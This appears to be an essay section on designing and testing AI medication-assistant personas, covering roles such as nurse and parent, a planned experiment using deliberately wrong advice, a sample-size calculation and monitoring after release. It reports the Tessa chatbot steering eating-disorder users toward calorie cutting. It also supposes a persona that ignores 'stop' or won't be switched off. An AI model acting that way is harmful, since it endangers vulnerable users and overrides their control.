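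The duties of a role are what people could reasonably expect from a human in it. Earp and colleagues hold that a good superior exercises sound judgment, takes responsibility for hard decisions and develops subordinates' abilities. An AI system may do some of this, but if it can't take responsibility, the company has to. A nurse persona also implies that someone will notice when a patient is getting worse. If Clara can't do that or pass the patient to someone who can, her title is misleading. *Interaction Readiness* (2026) adds that a system prompt can't settle an agent's authority in advance, because the right amount changes during a conversation. A medical assistant can fail by offering a diagnosis it has no authority to give, or by hedging so much that its answer is useless.

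Users need more than a consent form to stay in control. Manzini and colleagues point out that people often accept terms and conditions without reading them, and can't foresee everything they will later use an assistant for. But constant requests for consent would wear them out. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) recommends that users keep meaningful control over how deep and intense the relationship becomes. A lab could check whether the persona gives a reason when a user asks why, and whether it stops the first time it is told to. It could also check whether users can change the persona without losing anything important, such as their medication history, because otherwise they aren't really free to leave it.

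He should also be able to correct what the system has recorded about him. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of open-source personal agents, notes that an agent's memory can contain the agent's unconfirmed interpretations of the user. If a strict nurse persona recorded that he was "difficult about tablets", a gentler persona might take on the same judgment.

Who gains from a role matters because a caring role can hide a commercial interest. Earp and colleagues give the example of a chatbot funded by advertising, which might give biased advice to someone who believes it cares about them. They want companies to disclose such funding. The pharmacy chain has a milder conflict, since it sells the tablets that Clara tells the man to take. The chain's interests and the man's are mostly the same while he needs the tablets, but they differ when his doctor might stop one. A good test would be whether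 Clara ever suggests asking the doctor if he still needs them all.

When a user's capacity is reduced, a lab also has to decide whom the agent works for. In Chang and colleagues' study, some people with memory problems worried that the bot would report their driving to their children, while the caregivers wanted to control the bot themselves. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), which concerns generative AI for people with cognitive impairment, found that caregiver controls could make users less involved in managing their own information. Manzini and colleagues' analysis is limited to relationships that users enter voluntarily, so it doesn't settle what to do when a daughter installs Clara for her father. A sensible default would be for Clara to work for him, with exceptions that he and his daughter agree on while he can still understand them.

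### A medication assistant in four roles

Suppose it is nine o'clock and the man hasn't opened tonight's pill compartment. He may have forgotten, but Ding and colleagues point out that someone who misses a dose could also be confused, have side effects or have decided against taking it. Another reminder helps only if he forgot. The wording and decisions in this table are a synthesis.

| Role | What it says at nine | What the role implies | Decision |
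|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reminder | "Tonight's compartment is still full." | Accurate information | Allow |
| Coach | "You wanted to make this a habit. What got in the way?" | Help with a goal he chose | Allow once he has set the goal |
| Nurse | "Have the new tablets made you feel unwell? I can put you through to the pharmacist." | Clinical competence | Allow if a qualified person is available and the system doesn't claim a licence |
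| Parent | "I'm not going to bed until you've taken them." | Lasting concern and a right to insist | Don't let an operator impose it |

The neutral reminder implies the fewest promises, but it provides no way to learn why he missed the dose. A company could fix this with a plain question and a button that calls the pharmacist, without adding a persona.

A coach suits a man who keeps forgetting his tablets. It could help him link taking them to something he already does, such as brushing his teeth, and remind him less often as the habit forms. *Beyond Chat* (Zhou, 2025) warns that a coach that corrects people too much can reduce their confidence. A coach could also mistake a side effect for a lack of willpower, so it should ask why he missed a dose before encouraging him to try harder.

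The nurse role is the most useful of the four if the tablets are making him ill, but it also carries the heaviest duties. A company that can't afford to have a pharmacist on call should choose the reminder role rather than keep the nurse and add a disclaimer, because the title "nurse" would still suggest help that isn't available.

The parental role adds little to the reminder except insistence. If he forgot, the reminder is enough. If he is confused, insistence might lead him to take a second dose, and if he has side effects, he may hide them to avoid a scolding. If he has made an informed choice not to take the tablets, insistence pressures him to change it. Some people would find a parental voice comforting, but Clara could be affectionate and still take no for an answer. If a competent man asks her to talk like his mother, she could therefore do so without claiming a mother's authority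 over him.

This case against the parent persona rests on argument rather than experiment. A lab that wanted evidence would have to test whether the role changes what people do.

### Testing the roles with wrong advice

It would be unethical to give patients wrong advice about their own medicines, but a simulation can avoid that. Manzini and colleagues recommend testing how accurate an assistant's advice is and how willing people are to follow it, possibly in a controlled environment. Among the measures of agency that Ding and colleagues propose are perceived control and how well people perform without the agent afterwards. The rest of this design is a synthesis:

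1. Participants fill an on-screen pill organiser for an invented patient. The medicines are also invented, so nobody can apply a false rule to a real one. A sheet explains when the patient should take each medicine and which ones to keep apart.
2. The researchers randomly assign each person to a neutral reminder, a coach, a nurse, a parent or no adviser.
3. Everyone makes 12 choices. Those with an adviser give an answer, read the advice and then give a final answer. The advice is wrong four times, at the same points for every adviser.
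4. Participants rate how much control they felt.
5. They fill another organiser without help, once that day and again a week later.
6. The researchers explain the experiment and identify the wrong advice.

The advice has to be the same word for word, so only the adviser's name, picture and opening line should differ. A second experiment could vary the tone.

The main outcomes would be how often people follow wrong advice and how much more often they follow right advice than wrong advice (D). Participants could report how much control they felt by rating Toida's three statements about deciding, having alternatives and being guided. As in Avorn and Langer's jigsaw study, comparing the later unaided choices with those of the group without an adviser would show whether people who had help ended up doing worse than people who had none.

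Half of each group could also read the rule sheet and then work without it, because most patients, unlike the health workers in Rajasthan, don't know the rules.

### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose 30% of people follow a piece of wrong advice from the neutral reminder, and the lab wants to detect a rise to 40% with the parent. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

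n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. At a 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, which limits false alarms to one in 20 when the roles make no difference. At 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, which gives the experiment a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The calculation is then

n = 2.8² × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.1² ≈ 353

so the lab needs about 350 people per group, or roughly 1,750 for all five groups. If it compares the coach, the nurse and the parent with the reminder and applies a strict correction for making three comparisons, it needs about 470 per group.

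The formula assumes one piece of wrong advice per person. Giving each person four pieces provides more information, but less than four times as much, because someone who follows one piece is more likely to follow the next. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.3, about 170 people per group would be enough. The lab wouldn't know the correlation in advance, so it should plan for 350 per group unless a pilot study supports a smaller number.

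Detecting a change in D is harder because D combines two uncertain rates. If people followed 70% of the right advice in both groups, and each person saw one right and one wrong piece, the lab would need about 680 people per group to detect a fall in D from 40 points to 30. (This assumes that a person's two answers are unrelated.)

Finding no difference wouldn't show that the parent persona was safe. With 350 people per group and a rate of 30% in both, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 7 points, so the true rate could still be 6 points higher with the parent persona. A lab should decide beforehand how large a rise it would tolerate. To rule out a rise of 5 points with the same power, it would need about 1,300 people per group.

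If 1% of a system's advice is wrong, a 10-percentage-point rise in how often people follow its advice means they follow one more mistake for every 1,000 pieces of advice. For a company that sends a million pieces a day, that would be 1,000 more mistakes followed each day. The lab would have to weigh these against any extra correct advice that people followed.

Even in a large simulation, people may be less careful with an invented patient's medication than with their own, and half an hour with "Mum" is not like talking to her every night for a year. A clear rise in mistakes would be a good reason to hold the persona back, but a reassuring result would justify only a limited release with monitoring.

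### Monitoring after release

A system may not keep to the role its designers gave it. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association deployed in 2023 to support people with eating disorders. Tessa instead steered users towards cutting calories and monitoring their weight, and it eventually went offline. The paper uses terms from sociology to distinguish the prescribed role, which someone assigns, from the enacted role, which is what the system does.

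Ting and colleagues sorted replies from 7,515 support conversations into eight "role states", such as affirming, reflecting and directing, according to how the supporter responded and what kind of help they gave. A lab could use a similar method to see whether Clara was giving more orders than she did at launch. It would need to check that the labels work on its own conversations, since those in the study came from counselling, peer support and motivational interviewing. They also report that supporters changed role from one turn to the next 36% of the time in human–AI conversations, compared with 62% in human ones. That comparison is doubtful, because most of the text they class as human–AI comes from a dataset in which human counsellors gave the support.

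Transcripts don't show how users see the system, so Earp and colleagues recommend surveying them from time to time about its role. The pharmacy chain could ask, "Who decides whether you take your tablets?" If more people answered "Clara" each month, the chain would have a reason to change the persona, even if Clara had never claimed authority. Approval ratings are a poor substitute for these surveys, since people have given above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them.

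Monitoring could also measure deference to real mistakes rather than planted ones. When the company discovers that Clara has given wrong advice, it could compare how many people followed it under each persona before the correction. Users would have chosen their personas, so the comparison would be weaker than an experiment, but it would involve real decisions. The lab should repeat the experiment when it replaces the underlying model, because the old result may no longer apply.

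Some failures should count even if they are rare. Ding and colleagues argue that a good average shouldn't make up for severe failures, such as manipulation or taking an irreversible action without consent. If Clara helps 10,000 people remember their tablets but won't let one man switch her off, the lab still needs to fix that problem. Monitoring also has risks, because records of who refused which tablets are sensitive. Manzini and colleagues want appropriate consent for monitoring people's interactions after release. A lab could often use totals instead of tracking individuals.

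### Whether banning a role is paternalistic

A lab that refuses to let a competent woman have an AI "Mum" because it thinks the arrangement is bad for her is overriding her choice for her own good, which is what it objects to in the persona. Manzini and colleagues avoid some of this problem with a minimal standard. They want assistants to support personal growth for people who want it, but they don't think everyone has to use an assistant to improve themselves.

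The lab could reply that refusing to provide something is different from forbidding it. A pharmacist who won't scold a customer on request hasn't restricted the customer's freedom, since the customer can ask someone else. But this reply gets weaker if a few labs supply most assistants and all of those labs refuse. Banning a role also affects people who already rely on it, as the shutdown of user-built personas in China showed.

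The objection is strongest against a ban on a manner of speaking and much weaker against limits on the persona's power over the user. If a woman asks an assistant to call her "darling" and tell her to go to bed, the lab has little reason to refuse. It has a much better reason to prevent the persona from selling her things, ignoring her when she says "stop", or discouraging her from seeing friends, because those limits protect her ability to change her mind. She might still want a persona that ignores "stop" at bedtime, as in a Ulysses contract. Earp and colleagues suggest giving competent users that option, and a lab could offer it for a narrow purpose and a fixed period.

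Who chose the role matters too. When an operator uses a parental persona with every customer, most of them haven't asked for it, so refusing the operator doesn't override their choice. A lab could therefore stop operators from imposing parental authority on adults and still let an adult ask for a parental manner.
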